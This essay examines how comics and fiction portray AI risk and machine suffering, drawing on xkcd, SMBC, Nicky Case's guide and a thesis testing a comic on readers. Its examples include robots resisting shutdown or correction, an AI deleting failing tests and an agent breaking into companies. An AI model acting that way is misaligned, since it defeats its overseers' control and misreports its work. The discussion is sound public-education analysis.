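Isaac Asimov formally stated his Three Laws of Robotics in the short story "Runaround" in 1942, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. In xkcd's *The Three Laws of Robotics*, Munroe shortens these to "don't harm humans", "obey orders" and "protect yourself", puts them in all six possible orders and names the world that would result from each. The transcript in explain xkcd's *The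 Three Laws of Robotics* gives these results:

| First priority | Second priority | Third priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't harm humans | Obey orders | Protect yourself | Balanced world |
| Don't harm humans | Protect yourself | Obey orders | Frustrating world |
| Obey orders | Don't harm humans | Protect yourself | Killbot hellscape |
| Obey orders | Protect yourself | Don't harm humans | Killbot hellscape |
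| Protect yourself | Don't harm humans | Obey orders | Terrifying standoff |
| Protect yourself | Obey orders | Don't harm humans | Killbot hellscape |

In the frustrating world, a Mars rover laughs at an order to explore Mars, because it is cold there and the rover would die. In the standoff, a factory robot offers to make cars but will vaporise anyone who tries to unplug it. Munroe uses the same picture of robots firing missiles at one another among mushroom clouds for all three hellscapes.

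The hellscape appears exactly when obedience ranks above not harming humans. Munroe must be assuming that sooner or later somebody will order a robot to kill. A reader on the wiki concluded that evil humans are entirely to blame for the hellscapes, which makes the strip mostly about misuse, even though it seems to be about robot psychology.

In SelfAwarePatterns' *xkcd* (2015), a blogger doubted that the table's third ordering would inevitably end in a hellscape, and thought it was probably the closest to how robots will really work. Existing systems already put obedience first, more or less. The table also leaves out whose orders count. Another reader of the wiki noted that engineers put a lot of effort into making robots obey only authorised people, while Asimov's robots generally obey anybody. A factory robot that ignores strangers can still do terrible things for its owner, but far fewer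 people could start a war with it.

The green label "balanced world" is harder to defend. Instead of drawing a picture, Munroe refers readers to Asimov's stories, where many robots go wrong even with the laws in the correct order. In "Runaround", a robot with an unusually strong instinct for self-protection circles a hazard at the distance where the danger and its orders cancel out. The table also assumes that a robot understands "don't harm humans". One reader claimed that nobody has tried to program a robot never to harm a human, because doing so would be ridiculously complex. A robot surgeon has to cut people open, and a robot that also had to prevent harm, as Asimov's law requires, might take away people's cigarettes. Ranking three instructions is easy once a machine can interpret them as their author meant, but misalignment is largely about the cases where it can't.

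The blog Rad Geek People's Daily reproduces the strip but argues that imposing anything like the Three Laws on a truly intelligent robot would be evil. Munroe considers only the effects on people when he decides where the robot's survival should rank.

Some readers took the table as more than a joke. On the day the strip appeared, Beale (2015) shared it in *A Visual Explanation Why Isaac Asimov Put The Three Laws of Robotics* as an explanation of the order Asimov chose. The table does explain quite well why the order matters, and a reader can check all six cases in a minute.

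In the title text of xkcd's *Robots*, Munroe advises readers to be nervous about the people who can afford to build robots, not about the robots themselves. His March 2018 strip *Robot Future*, as described on explain xkcd, is a timeline that runs from "now" to the point at which AI can control unstoppable swarms of killer robots, then to the point at which AI becomes self-aware and rebels, followed by question marks. Munroe marks the stretch between the swarms and the rebellion as the part he is worried about, and the stretch after the rebellion as the part lots of people seem to worry about. In the title text he adds that flying robots already kill people, and that he worries about who gains power from the machines.

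The point about drones is sound, because people were using them to kill long before anyone claimed that a drone had a mind of its own. The joke is also a corrective to films, which often start the story at the rebellion. But the earlier danger isn't necessarily the bigger one, and people can worry about both. The timeline also makes the second danger depend on self-awareness, but the coding assistant in the earlier example of misalignment didn't need to be aware of anything to delete failing tests. A program with the same fault could control the swarms for decent commanders and still do harm they never wanted, well before the point that Munroe labels "self-aware".

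explain xkcd goes further and infers that Munroe trusts a sentient AI more than he trusts other people. The wiki's editors point to another of his strips for support, but the timeline itself only shows which period frightens him. He has also given a more practical reason for not fearing an uprising. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* quotes his view that "the robots would all break down or get stuck against walls". That is a good joke about hardware, though it offers no comfort about software that acts over a network.

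### Machines that take after their makers

Explain xkcd's *Superintelligent AIs* describes a strip from June 2022 in which three AIs, drawn as small glowing lumps, float above Cueball and a woman called Megan, lecturing. One is explaining what Alan Turing really meant by his test, in which a person tries to tell a computer from a human by talking to it. Another is describing an AI in a box. The third has invented a version of the trolley problem with three tracks. The
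 usual version asks whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. According to the caption, nobody should have been surprised, given that AI researchers made the AIs.

In this strip, the danger is boredom, and the claim is that an AI inherits the preoccupations of the people who build it. This is partly true, since developers choose what a system learns from and which answers they reward. But a language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, learns mostly from an enormous quantity of text by people outside AI research, so it picks up their interests as well. Fans gave the strip's unfinished sentences to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, which completed the sentence about the three tracks with "and the AI is on one of them". GPT-3 had evidently learned the genre's conventions, but its answer doesn't show what it would do if it controlled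 the switch.

It is harder to say whether an AI would inherit its makers' values as well as their way of talking. LessWrong users argued about this in *Image*, eleven years before the strip. One reasoned that people build an AI rather than picking one at random from all possible minds, so it will probably resemble them somewhat, just as people instinctively put faces on machines. Another replied that hardly anyone can capture human values the way nearly anyone can doodle a recognisable face. Others cited cars with air bags as machines that already contain a human value, the wish not to die in a crash. The first user concluded that AIs built by people might be less alien than the pessimists feared and still be dangerous. Munroe's lumps talk like graduate students and nobody in the panel can make them stop, so they fit that description fairly well.

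In the title text, Munroe reverses a line from *Jurassic Park*. His scientists were so busy asking whether they should that they never asked whether they could. This was already out of date as a picture of the field when he drew it. According to explain xkcd, the strip may have been a response to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had just claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient. Lemoine may well have been wrong, but Google had clearly built a machine that could convince an engineer it was sentient.

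*SMBC comic*, a LessWrong thread, discusses a Weinersmith strip that deals more directly with an AI's goals. In the strip, a badly programmed AI maximises average happiness, and Felix is a "utility monster", the philosophers' term for a creature that gets far more happiness out of anything than other people do. Readers worked out where such a goal would lead. Suppose ten people have a happiness of 5 each and Felix has 100. The AI can raise the average from about 13.6 to 100 by killing the other ten. If its goal were total happiness instead, killing them would lower the total by 50, and it would do better to make copies of Felix, each adding 100.

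Of these strips, this one shows misalignment most clearly. Somebody wrote down a goal that sounded kind, and the AI carried it out without malice or rebellion. The premise is less convincing, because companies don't usually sell an AI with a single formula for human happiness and the power to act on it, and real examples of misalignment tend to be smaller and less dramatic.

### What fits into four panels

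A cartoonist can convey a fairly abstract idea in very little space. *SMBC discusses the Singularity* describes, panel by panel, Weinersmith's comic about the history of tool use. A person applies a wrench to a rock, then a chain of linked wrenches to a tower, and then the chain to his own head. In the last panel the wrenches form a loop and the person is gone. The comic is about AI that improves itself, with each version building a better one. Enthusiasts use the term "Singularity" for the point at which such improvement would take AI far beyond human abilities.

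The strip leaves out how fast the self-improvement loop goes, what it runs on and what might slow it down. A forum user doubted that anyone who didn't already know about self-improving AI would understand the strip. That seems right, and *AI-Box Experiment* has a milder version of the same problem, although Cueball spends a panel explaining the idea.

Scott Adams's office comic *Dilbert* made AI self-improvement easier to follow by giving the machine a grudge. *Worried About Robots* (Keay, 2015) reproduces the dialogue, in which a robot thanks Dilbert for teaching it to write code, tells him it can now reprogram itself and asks whether that worries him. When he asks if it should, the robot replies, "You tell me, oppressor." The last word makes the strip funny, but it also changes the subject from an unpredictable machine to one with a political grievance.

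Last-panel reversals work well in webcomics about AI because so many people already know the story from films. Readers expect the AI to want freedom, for example, but it turns out to want to stay in its box. 404 Tech Support (2013) describes an SMBC strip in which people and technology swap roles, with fatal results. A reader who laughs at such a twist learns that the film plot is a cliché, but may learn nothing about what is likely to happen.

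Munroe's stick figures also differ from the solitary genius that films have taught audiences to expect. Cueball has no face, fortune or tragic past, and he could be anyone who works with computers. The AI sits on the floor between two people having a chat. David Revoy avoids the lone inventor too. His comic *The Amphora of Great Intelligence (AGI) Part 2* shows AI developers as a crowd of wizards chanting around a giant jar full of books. One of them has thrown out a few volumes and promises better results. The rejects include an onion, for the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, and something like the mascot of the discussion site Reddit. The joke is about what developers feed to their systems, and it shows that a cartoonist can explain part of how AI works by finding the right object to draw.

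A cartoonist will have trouble drawing a 10 percent chance of extinction, because the robots in the picture are either killing people or not. Rall puts the estimates in the text accompanying his editorial cartoon, *A.G.I. Does Not Approve of This Cartoon*, where he cites a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer's warning of a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within decades. Comics also leave out institutions. In Munroe's strip, no company owns the box, no inspector has visited it, and no law governs who may open it. Readers would find very little guidance on what anyone should do about AI.

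Longer comics have room for more, but they aren't always clear. In the long-running webcomic *Freefall*, robots find ways around their restrictions. A reader on the wiki's page about the Three Laws says the comic also shows that a robot would have to obey an order to wipe out an entire non-human species. *Questionable Content* has had thinking machines from the start, but it follows a small group of friends around a coffee shop, and AI is mostly part of the setting. In *Comic about the Singularity*, one LessWrong reader recommended *Dresden Codak* for its story about the singularity, while another had given up on it because the plot was too hard to follow.

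### How AI safety forums took the jokes

That thread, from January 2010 or earlier, began with an SMBC strip about the singularity. The person who posted it liked the comic but said its author clearly hadn't read Yudkowsky's essays on the subject. Another reader found the strip insightful, "half unintentionally". Others mainly debated whether a cartoon deserved its own thread.

By October 2010, a user had started *The Singularity in the Zeitgeist*, a list of references to the Singularity in popular culture. The user thought that tracking these references was part of public relations, and asked people to note whether each one was serious or mocking. Contributors went through the webcomic SMBC strip by strip, briefly describing each. One strip showed technological risks growing more severe as technology advanced, and another had an "almost-Friendly" machine, whose goals nearly matched human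 values. In *The Singularity in Dinosaur Comics*, users welcomed a strip as a sign that their version of the idea was catching on. One noted that the strip left out friendly AI, the part that set the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, apart from other enthusiasts.

*Image* criticises an SMBC strip, which its full title calls "another uninformed perspective on risks from AI". It argues that people generally know about the risks but don't take them seriously, or don't see why a bad outcome should be the rule rather than the exception. It concludes that telling people that risks exist is pointless, and that campaigners should explain what the risks are.

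Several people defended the cartoonist. One read the strip as a parody of robot rebellions in science fiction, not a forecast. Another thought it silly to assume that authors write unrealistic stories out of ignorance, when they may simply care more about plot, brevity or a laugh. A third thought the strip made a serious point, that people who assume an AI will be hostile may make it so. The defenders seem to have the better case. A joke about extinction is poor evidence that its author doesn't believe in extinction, since people constantly joke about death and still expect to die. Weinersmith acknowledged, in a remark on a May 2026 strip quoted in *PhD-level intelligence?* (Liberman, 2026), that people in the field had probably been making the same joke for 20 years.

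The complaint was also about readers. One user in the thread reported that a highly intelligent friend had shared the strip on Facebook as "Reason #217 why the singularity isn't that big of a thing", and aske­d for a short way to correct him. Somebody suggested "Webcomics aren't real". Judging by the number, the friend had probably made up his mind long before he saw the comic. People who took the singularity seriously also shared such cartoons. Danaylov (2011), in *Change of Plans*, posted one about killing all humans that was already circulating among singularity enthusiasts, and said he had laughed at it a dozen times.

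Splice Today's *I, A.I* argues that people laugh at machines that behave like humans, and that the laughter helps them avoid thinking about the danger. If so, that would support the complaint, but laughing at something can also keep it in mind, and the essay has no data to show which happens.

Other forum users saw the comics as a way to introduce people to the subject. In *SMBC on choosing your simulations carefully*, one of them praised Weinersmith for showing in a few images why hard problems are hard, and proposed an index of his strips for newcomers who might find formal essays intimidating. Another suggested paying him to illustrate Yudkowsky's writings. Enthusiasts who drew their own comics found it difficult to get such ideas across. *The Button* is a darkly humorous comic about an AI that keeps pursuing a button after the button is gone. Its creator had to explain in the comments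 that the machine cared about the button and not about humans, and one reader was still working out what the button stood for.

None of these people measured whether the strips changed anyone's opinions, so any claim that such comics make readers more or less worried about AI is a guess. A cheap survey experiment could test this. Researchers could show one group *Robot Future*, another an unrelated strip and a third the point of *Robot Future* in plain prose, then ask all three about misuse and loss of control. The closest thing to data is a reader poll by the webcomic Joy of Tech, which asked whether readers worried about AI taking over and perhaps making humans extinct. Every answer came with a joke. For example, people who chose "no" were told that they were already in a tube in the Matrix, generating power. Of 271 entries, 35 percent were for "no", 21 percent for "a little bit", 6 percent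 for "a lot" and 23 percent for "I can't wait!".

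## Can a comic teach people about AI safety?

A joke by Munroe or Weinersmith can be good even if it baffles some readers, but an explainer comic fails to teach if its readers don't understand the idea or have forgotten it a month later. It can fail even if readers enjoy it, since people often like an explanation they couldn't repeat. Changing opinions is a separate matter, because readers can understand an argument and reject it, or accept its conclusion without following it.

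### A robot maid and a clean house

*AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* is a long illustrated web guide by Nicky Case, whose earlier interactive explainers include *The Evolution of Trust*. Case made it with Hack Club, a worldwide community of teenage programmers. The introduction and first part, published in May 2024, cover the history and possible futures of AI. The second part, published in August 2024, covers the problems, and the third, published in December 2025, covers the proposed solutions. Most of the guide is chatty prose, with comics starring a robot catboy maid.

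In one strip, a human orders the robot to keep the house clean. The robot works out that humans cause the mess, so it throws the human out.

In Case's comic, a robot told to clean a house evicts the owner. The robot heard the order correctly, and its reasoning is sound. The owner also wanted to live in the house but never said so, because a human cleaner wouldn't need to be told. A rule against eviction wouldn't help much, since the robot could still lock the owner in the bathroom or ban cooking. To be safe, the owner would have to list everything that cleaning might affect, and would probably forget something. Anyone who has lived in a house can follow this example, whereas Weinersmith's strip about Felix makes a similar point only to readers who know what a utility monster is.

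The strip is less helpful about where an AI's goals come from. A modern system picks up its goals in training, not from one English sentence, and they may not be quite what its developers intended. A chatbot asked to plan the cleaning would almost certainly infer that the owner wants to stay. So a reader of the strip could conclude that the problem is careless wording and that longer instructions would fix it.

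In the prose, Case divides the technical problems into "logic" and "intuition". The maid has a logic problem, because it reaches the stated goal by a route nobody wanted. Problems of intuition come from learning. A system may pick up prejudices from its data, or work well in familiar situations and fail in new ones. Case thinks a partial failure may be worse than a complete one, because an AI that keeps its skills but has the wrong goals will pursue those goals skilfully, which is harder to draw than an eviction.

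Case also reminds readers that an AI, like a nuclear bomb, can be dangerous without being conscious, although the guide's main character is a robot with a personality.

The guide quickly drew recommendations. In *“AI Safety for Fleshy Humans” an AI Safety explainer by Nicky Case*, habryka (2024) recommended it to LessWrong on 3 May and thought it looked pretty good, though the first part wasn't very deep. FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, suggested it to people who found the subject fuzzy and didn't want to trust AI companies blindly. Neither recommendation is evidence that a fifteen-year-old can follow the guide.

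The most detailed criticism came from a LessWrong reader who liked the guide. Case describes AI before 2000 as all logic and no intuition, and AI after 2000 as good at intuition but poor at logic. The reader dated the change to 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and noted that chess programs still rely mostly on explicit search. Case also wrote that AI didn't reach 95 percent accuracy at classifying images until 2021. The reader replied that people don't reach that score on the same test. Even a practised human allowed five guesses per picture got about 5 percent wrong, and a neural network did better in 2015. Case's version therefore makes it look as if machines caught up with people about six years later than they did.

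Case added flashcards to help readers remember what they had learned. The same reader's more serious complaint was that much of the guide argues that AI safety is important more than it explains it, and that flashcards don't suit an argument. This seems a fair criticism of the introduction, which sets out to correct five misconceptions. It answers the first, that AI safety is a fringe concern, mainly by naming eminent researchers who are worried. Case also names two prominent doubters, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, and admits that an appeal to authority isn't enough. But the summary at the end still lists "It's not a fringe concern" among the things to take away, and a student who drills that is memorising the conclusion of an argument. The complaint doesn't apply to the maid strip, because readers can check the robot's reasoning.

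Explainers about AI also go out of date quickly. In 2024 Case used pictures to show that image generators couldn't reliably arrange four coloured objects as instructed, but by December 2025 they could. Case planned to use a chessboard in its starting position instead, which the generators had still got wrong in July, but found that they could now draw that too. The introduction still contains Case's 2024 claim that current AI isn't a huge threat to jobs or safety, apart from scams that use faked media. Yet in a note from December 2025, Case reports the first confirmed instance of an AI agent breaking into major technology companies and government agencies. The maid strip has aged better because it makes no claim about what current AI can do.

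### Sugar, buttons and a dead scientist

*Demystifying “Alignment” through a Comic* covers why an AI might resist correction, a later step in the argument. Its AI is a blob that wants sugar. A person watches the blob's attempts and selects the ones that make progress. As the blob becomes more capable, it has a reason to stop the person from pressing a button, and in an early version it bit off the person's finger.

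LessWrong readers praised the drawings but said parts were confusing. One expected people to ask how software could bite anybody, and the author changed the scene. The same reader doubted that many people knew the phrase "save scumming", which gamers use for reloading a saved game until things go well, and suggested "trial and error" instead. Another found too many unexplained leaps in the writing and advised the author to sit down with people from the intended audience and find out where they became bored or confused.

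A teacher planned to make the comic required reading in a course on psychology and AI. The teacher expected students to ask why the blob, if it is clever enough to change its strategy so radically, doesn't also decide to want money or power instead of sugar. The usual answer is that the blob would judge any new goal by the goal it already has. If it stopped wanting sugar, it would get less sugar, so it has no reason to change. It might well pursue money and power, but only as ways of getting sugar. A comic needs to include this explanation to convince readers who think of the question.

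Another reader objected on technical grounds that the person in the comic judges how the blob solves the task as well as how far it has got, and could reject any blob that began to study the buttons. A blob might confuse the person by accident, for example by moving in front of the sugar, but elaborate deception takes many steps, and the reader thought it very unlikely to arise by chance if nobody was selecting for it. This objection is good where a person watches closely, but weaker where a computer grades only the results, because a trick that produces the right result then scores as well as honest work.

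The author has since added a note saying that the comic records an earlier perspective. Later work in logic led the author to reject several basic assumptions of mainstream alignment research, though the author adds that this implies nothing about whether AI is risky. Students who read the comic for a course will learn an argument that its author no longer fully accepts.

*The Button* caused more confusion. A robot kills a human scientist, and by the end the AI has turned the solar system into a giant defence system for a button. One reader, who had spent 23 years in a laboratory that studied learning in the brain and now worked on alignment, couldn't tell why the robot killed the scientist. The creator explained that the button was a metaphor for backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The reader replied that the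 comic would then be about an AI that doesn't want to learn, which is odd because learning facts helps with almost any goal. The reader thought an AI that resisted a change to its goals would make more sense, and suggested labelling the button "shut down". The creator at first thought the reader had misunderstood the technical point but eventually agreed to revise the comic.

Readers liked the art in this comic too, but it lacked a sentence or two of reasoning at the moment when the machine turns on the human. Case's maid strip includes that reasoning by showing the robot infer that humans cause the mess before it acts.

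These comics mostly assume that dangerous AI is possible and try to explain why. In *Meet AI*, Falaah Arif Khan asks whether the existential threat is real at all. She also asks why media coverage of AI is so far from the reality of research, why models misbehave in the real world and how a "gold rush mentality" took hold among researchers. In the abstract of a conference talk, Khan (2022) suggested that people who design AI systems should stop taking themselves so seriously and challenge the field's "catechisms". A class that read *Meet AI* alongside Case's introduction would at least learn that people disagree about how important existential risk is. Other comics are about education itself, such as Landherr and Naro's *The Worst-Case Scenario* (2025), which is about AI and teaching.

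### Testing a comic on 50 readers

Yi (2025) created a comic called *Black Box* for a master's thesis at Leiden University, *How do science comics convey scientific information?*, and tested its effect on readers' views. In the comic, a future government uses an AI system to score its citizens. The system labels an elderly man an abuser of medical resources because he has four chemotherapy sessions a month, and he loses his right to treatment. When a journalist, Astraea, tries to appeal for him, the system reports that only 12 percent of similar appeals succeed, and her own score then collapses.

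Minerva, a former engineer on the system, tells Astraea that it relies too heavily on 20-year-old data about insurance fraud. It is also unusually tolerant of mistakes by certain groups. The villain is an official who knows about the bias and uses the system anyway. After a public outcry, the government has to disclose how the scoring works and let people appeal to a human. The comic covers biased data, decisions that nobody can explain and misuse by people in power, but not an AI that escapes human control.

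Yi had a week to recruit readers through LinkedIn, Reddit, Facebook and WeChat, and 50 people completed the questionnaire. Nearly two-thirds were in their twenties and more than 80 percent had at least a master's degree, so they weren't typical of the public. They rated seven statements from 1 to 5 before reading the comic and again immediately afterward. The first three statements in the table made up a "knowledge" score and the other four an "attitude" score. Yi had no comparison group, for lack of time and resources.

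| Statement, shortened | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can be used in the judicial field | Agree or strongly agree | 42% | 48% |
| Algorithms may be biased and unfair | Strongly agree | 32% | 40% |
| It is hard to explain AI decisions fully | Strongly agree | 34% | 44% |
| AI can make the courts more efficient and fair | Agree or completely agree | 48% | 40% |
| AI in social governance has more advantages than disadvantages | Disagree or completely disagree | 28% | 36% |
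| I would accept more AI-assisted decisions in daily life | Agree | 48% | 42% |
| The risk may also lie in how people use or abuse AI | Average score out of 5 | 4.48 | 4.44 |

Each of the 50 readers accounts for two percentage points, so the largest rise on a knowledge statement in the table is five people. The average knowledge score went from 3.81 to 3.89. It rose for 23 readers, fell for 16 and stayed the same for 11. The p-value was 0.264. If the comic had no average effect, about a quarter of such studies would still find a difference at least this big. Yi's figures are compatible with an average change between a fall of about 0.06 points and a rise of about 0.22. Yi would have needed around 300 readers to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed.

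The questions measure agreement rather than knowledge, a problem that a bigger sample wouldn't have solved. A reader who concluded from *Black Box* that AI has no place in a courtroom might give the first statement a lower mark, which would count as a loss of knowledge. Neutral answers to the second statement rose from one to seven, which could mean that the comic confused people or made them think harder. A better test of comprehension would give readers a case they hadn't seen. After the maid strip, for example, a researcher could ask what might go wrong if a school told a program to reduce the number of bullying reports. Someone who answers that the program might make reports harder to file has understood the strip.

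Yi concludes that the dystopian comic made readers more cautious and critical. The answers about governance and daily life somewhat support this, but the thesis reports no significance tests for the attitude statements. On whether AI can improve the courts, agreement fell, but disagreement also fell, from 26 to 12 percent, while neutral answers rose from 26 to 42 percent. (The reported second-round percentages add up to only 94, so at least one must be wrong.) If those figures are roughly right, some readers became less sceptical about AI in the courts after reading the comic.

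The last statement in the table, that the risk may lie in human use and abuse, is close to the moral of the story. In her final speech, Astraea says that the real crisis lies with powerful people who exploit known flaws. But 96 percent of Yi's readers already agreed with the statement before they read the comic, so there was almost nobody left to persuade, at least among the people who chose to take part.

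Readers gave an average of 3.84 out of 5 to the statement that they now knew more about the risks of AI, and 3.82 to the statement that they wanted to know more. Yi takes the first figure to mean that most readers believed they had gained knowledge, but this doesn't show that they had, and their before-and-after scores hardly changed. Some readers also told Yi informally that the comic had too much text.

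The thesis also claims that comics are especially good at crossing language barriers. The 12 readers with the weakest English gained the most, rising from 3.45 to 3.61, while the five native speakers fell from 4.00 to 3.93. Neither change is statistically significant, and the language groups add up to 51 people, although the study had only 50. People with low first scores also tend to score a little higher the second time, whatever they read in between.

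### Comics against plain text

Yi summarises several experiments by other researchers that compared science comics with ordinary text. In one from 2014, Lin and colleagues randomly gave 194 adults either a comic or a text booklet about nanotechnology, with identical content. Both groups understood the subject better afterwards and felt more positive about it. The comic seemed to make people more interested in learning further, while the booklet seemed to make them less interested.

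Wayne and colleagues found something similar in 2024 among students who weren't majoring in biology. They randomly assigned the students to a comic, an academic article, a popular-science abstract or a control group. The comic conveyed as much knowledge as the article. Students given the comic were more likely to finish it, and only the comic group said they would be willing to seek out reading on scientific topics in future.

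In 1996 Delp and Jones found a clearer benefit from pictures. They randomly assigned patients leaving hospital with cuts to receive wound care instructions either with cartoons or as text alone. Those who got the cartoons were better at reading and understanding the instructions, and the benefit was greater for less educated patients. But these patients had a wound to look after and instructions for doing so, while a teenager reading about a robot maid has no such task.

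Yi's result looks less typical beside these studies, since the nanotechnology comic produced a measurable gain and *Black Box* didn't. A likely reason is that most adults know little about nanotechnology, while Yi's 50 readers, who were mostly young and highly educated, already agreed with much of the comic's message. Their results aren't enough to conclude that comics can't teach AI safety.

The stronger studies also give little reason to think that a comic explains an idea better than well-written prose with the same content. Comics do seem better at keeping people reading, which matters a great deal for a web guide that teenagers can close at any moment. Opinions about nanotechnology improved in both of Lin's groups, so the shift probably came from the content common to both. A comic about AI may therefore change more minds than an essay mainly because more people finish it.

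Yi didn't test readers again later, so the thesis doesn't show whether they remembered anything. Case's flashcards, at least, are meant to help readers remember. They use spaced repetition, in which the gap before the next review grows each time the reader remembers the answer. If the gap doubles every time, the reviews fall on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 15 of them would in theory cover about 90 years. Case admits this works less well in practice. The LessWrong reader who objected to the flashcards guessed that hardly anyone would use them.

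## How does fiction portray suffering machines, and do audiences come to care about them?

Whether a machine is conscious matters little in Case's guide, but a story about a suffering machine depends on it, because most people don't think they can be cruel to something that feels nothing. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* defines sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, and the "moral circle" as the boundary around the beings whose treatment matters morally. A writer who wants readers to put a machine inside that circle has to convince them that it has feelings, even though nobody can observe them.

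To portray a suffering machine, writers can give it a human face or a memory of earlier pain, make it a copy of a person's mind, or tell the story from its point of view.

### A boy at the Flesh Fair

Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) wins sympathy for David, a robot child, mostly through the face of Haley Joel Osment, the child actor who plays him. A company places David with a couple whose son is seriously ill. The mother, Monica, reads David a series of words that makes him love her permanently. After her son recovers, trouble at home leads her to give David up. She abandons him in a forest because the company would destroy him if she returned him.

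Showmen later capture David for a Flesh Fair, where a crowd pays to watch unwanted robots being destroyed. The crowd cheers as several of them die without much protest. When David screams and begs, the crowd turns on the showman. Someone shouts that robots don't plead for their lives, so the spectators may well think they are saving a human boy. The robots that died before him could have felt just as much as he did, but they looked less human and protested less.

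Experiments with real robots suggest that Spielberg chose effective methods. The research review *Is it possible for people to develop a sense of empathy* describes one experiment in which the detail of a humanoid robot's facial movements affected people's emotional responses. In another, people's empathy for a robot depended on whether the story it told was sad, funny or neutral.

A scene of torture may also help convince the audience that the machine has a mind, a belief the scene depends on. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* cites earlier work by Ward and colleagues, who found that people saw more mind in robots when someone harmed them. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* repeated this kind of experiment with short written scenes and found the more complicated result that its title describes.

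Near the start of the film, the scientist who will design David stabs a female robot in the hand and asks what he did to her feelings. She replies that he did it to her hand. He then proposes to build a robot that can love. The film presents his success as a given, but he could instead have built a robot that gives a better answer and feels no more than she does.

### Copies of people

The short story "Lena" (2021), by the British writer who calls himself qntm, is written as an encyclopaedia article from the future about the first working computer copy of a human brain. The story has hardly any plot, and the copy has no face. The brain belonged to a young researcher, Miguel Acevedo, and people all over the world now run copies of it to do work. The article explains which tasks the copy suits, how to keep it cooperative and how soon it deteriorates under a heavy workload. Acevedo himself came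 to want every copy deleted.

Each copy starts from the same file, so it wakes up cheerful and eager to hear what experiment it will be part of. It doesn't know that people worked earlier copies until they broke down, but the reader does. The article never calls any of this suffering, and its flat tone makes it horrible.

qntm assumes that running a scan of Acevedo's brain produces someone who feels. Some philosophers think a sufficiently exact working copy of a brain would have a mind, because they think the brain's organisation is what matters. Others reply that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. If the first group is right, an exact copy would have whatever makes people suffer, which is a far better reason for concern than a sad face. But the argument doesn't cover today's chatbots, because nobody made them by copying a brain.

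"White Christmas" (2014), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, starts from the same assumption and shows the audience what the copy experiences. A wealthy woman, Greta, has a copy of her mind made to run her house, since it already knows how she likes her toast. The copy thinks she is Greta and refuses to work. Matt, the technician, speeds up her sense of time so that she spends three weeks alone in an empty white room while he waits a few seconds. When that fails, he makes her spend six months there, and the memory of it leaves her begging for something to do.

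Another character, Joe, calls this slavery, while Matt excuses it by saying the copy is only code. By then viewers have seen her situation from the inside and can hardly take Matt's side. At the end, a police officer sets a different copy's clock to a thousand years a minute and goes home for Christmas, a rate at which the copy would live through 1.44 million years in one day. In a later episode, "Black Museum", visitors can electrocute an uploaded man again and again.

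### Machines that people live with

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) follows Ana, a former zookeeper who takes a job training digients, software creatures that live in a virtual world and learn to talk. After the company that sells them as pets goes out of business, Ana and a few other owners go on raising theirs for years. Their virtual world empties, and the owners can't afford to have the digients rewritten for a new one. A firm that makes sexual companions offers to pay for the rewrite if it can copy the digients and train the copies to enjoy their customers. One digient, Marco, wants to accept, and his owner has to decide whether Marco is mature enough to make that choice.

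The original company limited how much pain its digients could feel, so that sadists would lose interest in them. This practical measure assumes that digients can feel pain, and Chiang doesn't offer a scientific test for whether they can. The owners in his story come to believe in their digients through daily contact, much as parents and pet owners do.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) defends this sort of evidence using Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me* (2019), in which Adam, an android, reports a crime that his owner helped to conceal. It argues that readers accept Adam's moral convictions as genuine because of their effects on people's lives, not because anyone has verified that he is conscious. That is probably true of readers, but such effects are not enough to show that a machine has convictions. A bank's fraud detector also reports crimes, with large effects on people's lives, and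 nobody thinks it has convictions.

Mark Stanley's *Freefall* tells a story about safeguards from the point of view of those who have to live with them. Florence, a spaceship engineer, is a genetically engineered wolf whose mind follows the same design as those of the planet's robots. She has to obey humans' direct orders, even foolish ones. In a long storyline, a company man tries to send the robots a program that would reduce their mental abilities, and Florence has to find a way to stop it without breaking the rules she has to follow.

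If the robots have feelings, the program is something like brain damage inflicted on millions of people, and if they don't, it is a drastic safety update. The *xkcd* strips on robots consider only what happens to humans, so the two comics show different sides of the same problem. Stanley also uses Florence to get around doubts about machine feelings. She is a furry animal with a wet nose, and few readers will doubt that she has feelings. Once they learn that the robots think the way she does, they are likely to believe that the robots have feelings too.

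The machine in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) suffers but gets very little sympathy. AM, a military supercomputer, becomes conscious and kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it tortures for 109 years. The narrator, one of the five, explains that AM hates people because they gave it a mind and no way to use it. Its suffering is a motive for cruelty, rather than what makes it a victim, as in the other stories. Ellison needs AM to have feelings because an unfeeling computer might exterminate humanity but would have no reason to keep five people alive to hurt them.

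AM can both feel and act on its own, and fiction often treats these abilities as one, though a machine could have either without the other. Researchers have started to separate them in experiments, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) treats them as distinct ideas that people have when they interact with AI.

### The question the stories settle in advance

A novelist can decide that a machine feels, but researchers who study real systems can't. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes tests on a chatbot-style system, one of which involved harsh criticism and demeaning language. The researchers thought they couldn't rule out that the model had welfare, so they had to accept that they might be harming it. They considered dropping the unpleasant material or stopping altogether, but went ahead partly because the results might protect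 many future systems. In another of their experiments, the model could always avoid the unpleasant questions.

A plea like the one David uses to convince a crowd would be poor evidence that a language model suffers. The model learns from human writing, which includes many pleas for mercy, so it can produce a moving one whether or not it feels anything. A lack of complaints is also poor evidence that a model doesn't suffer, since its developers may have trained it not to complain.

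### Science fiction and mind uploading

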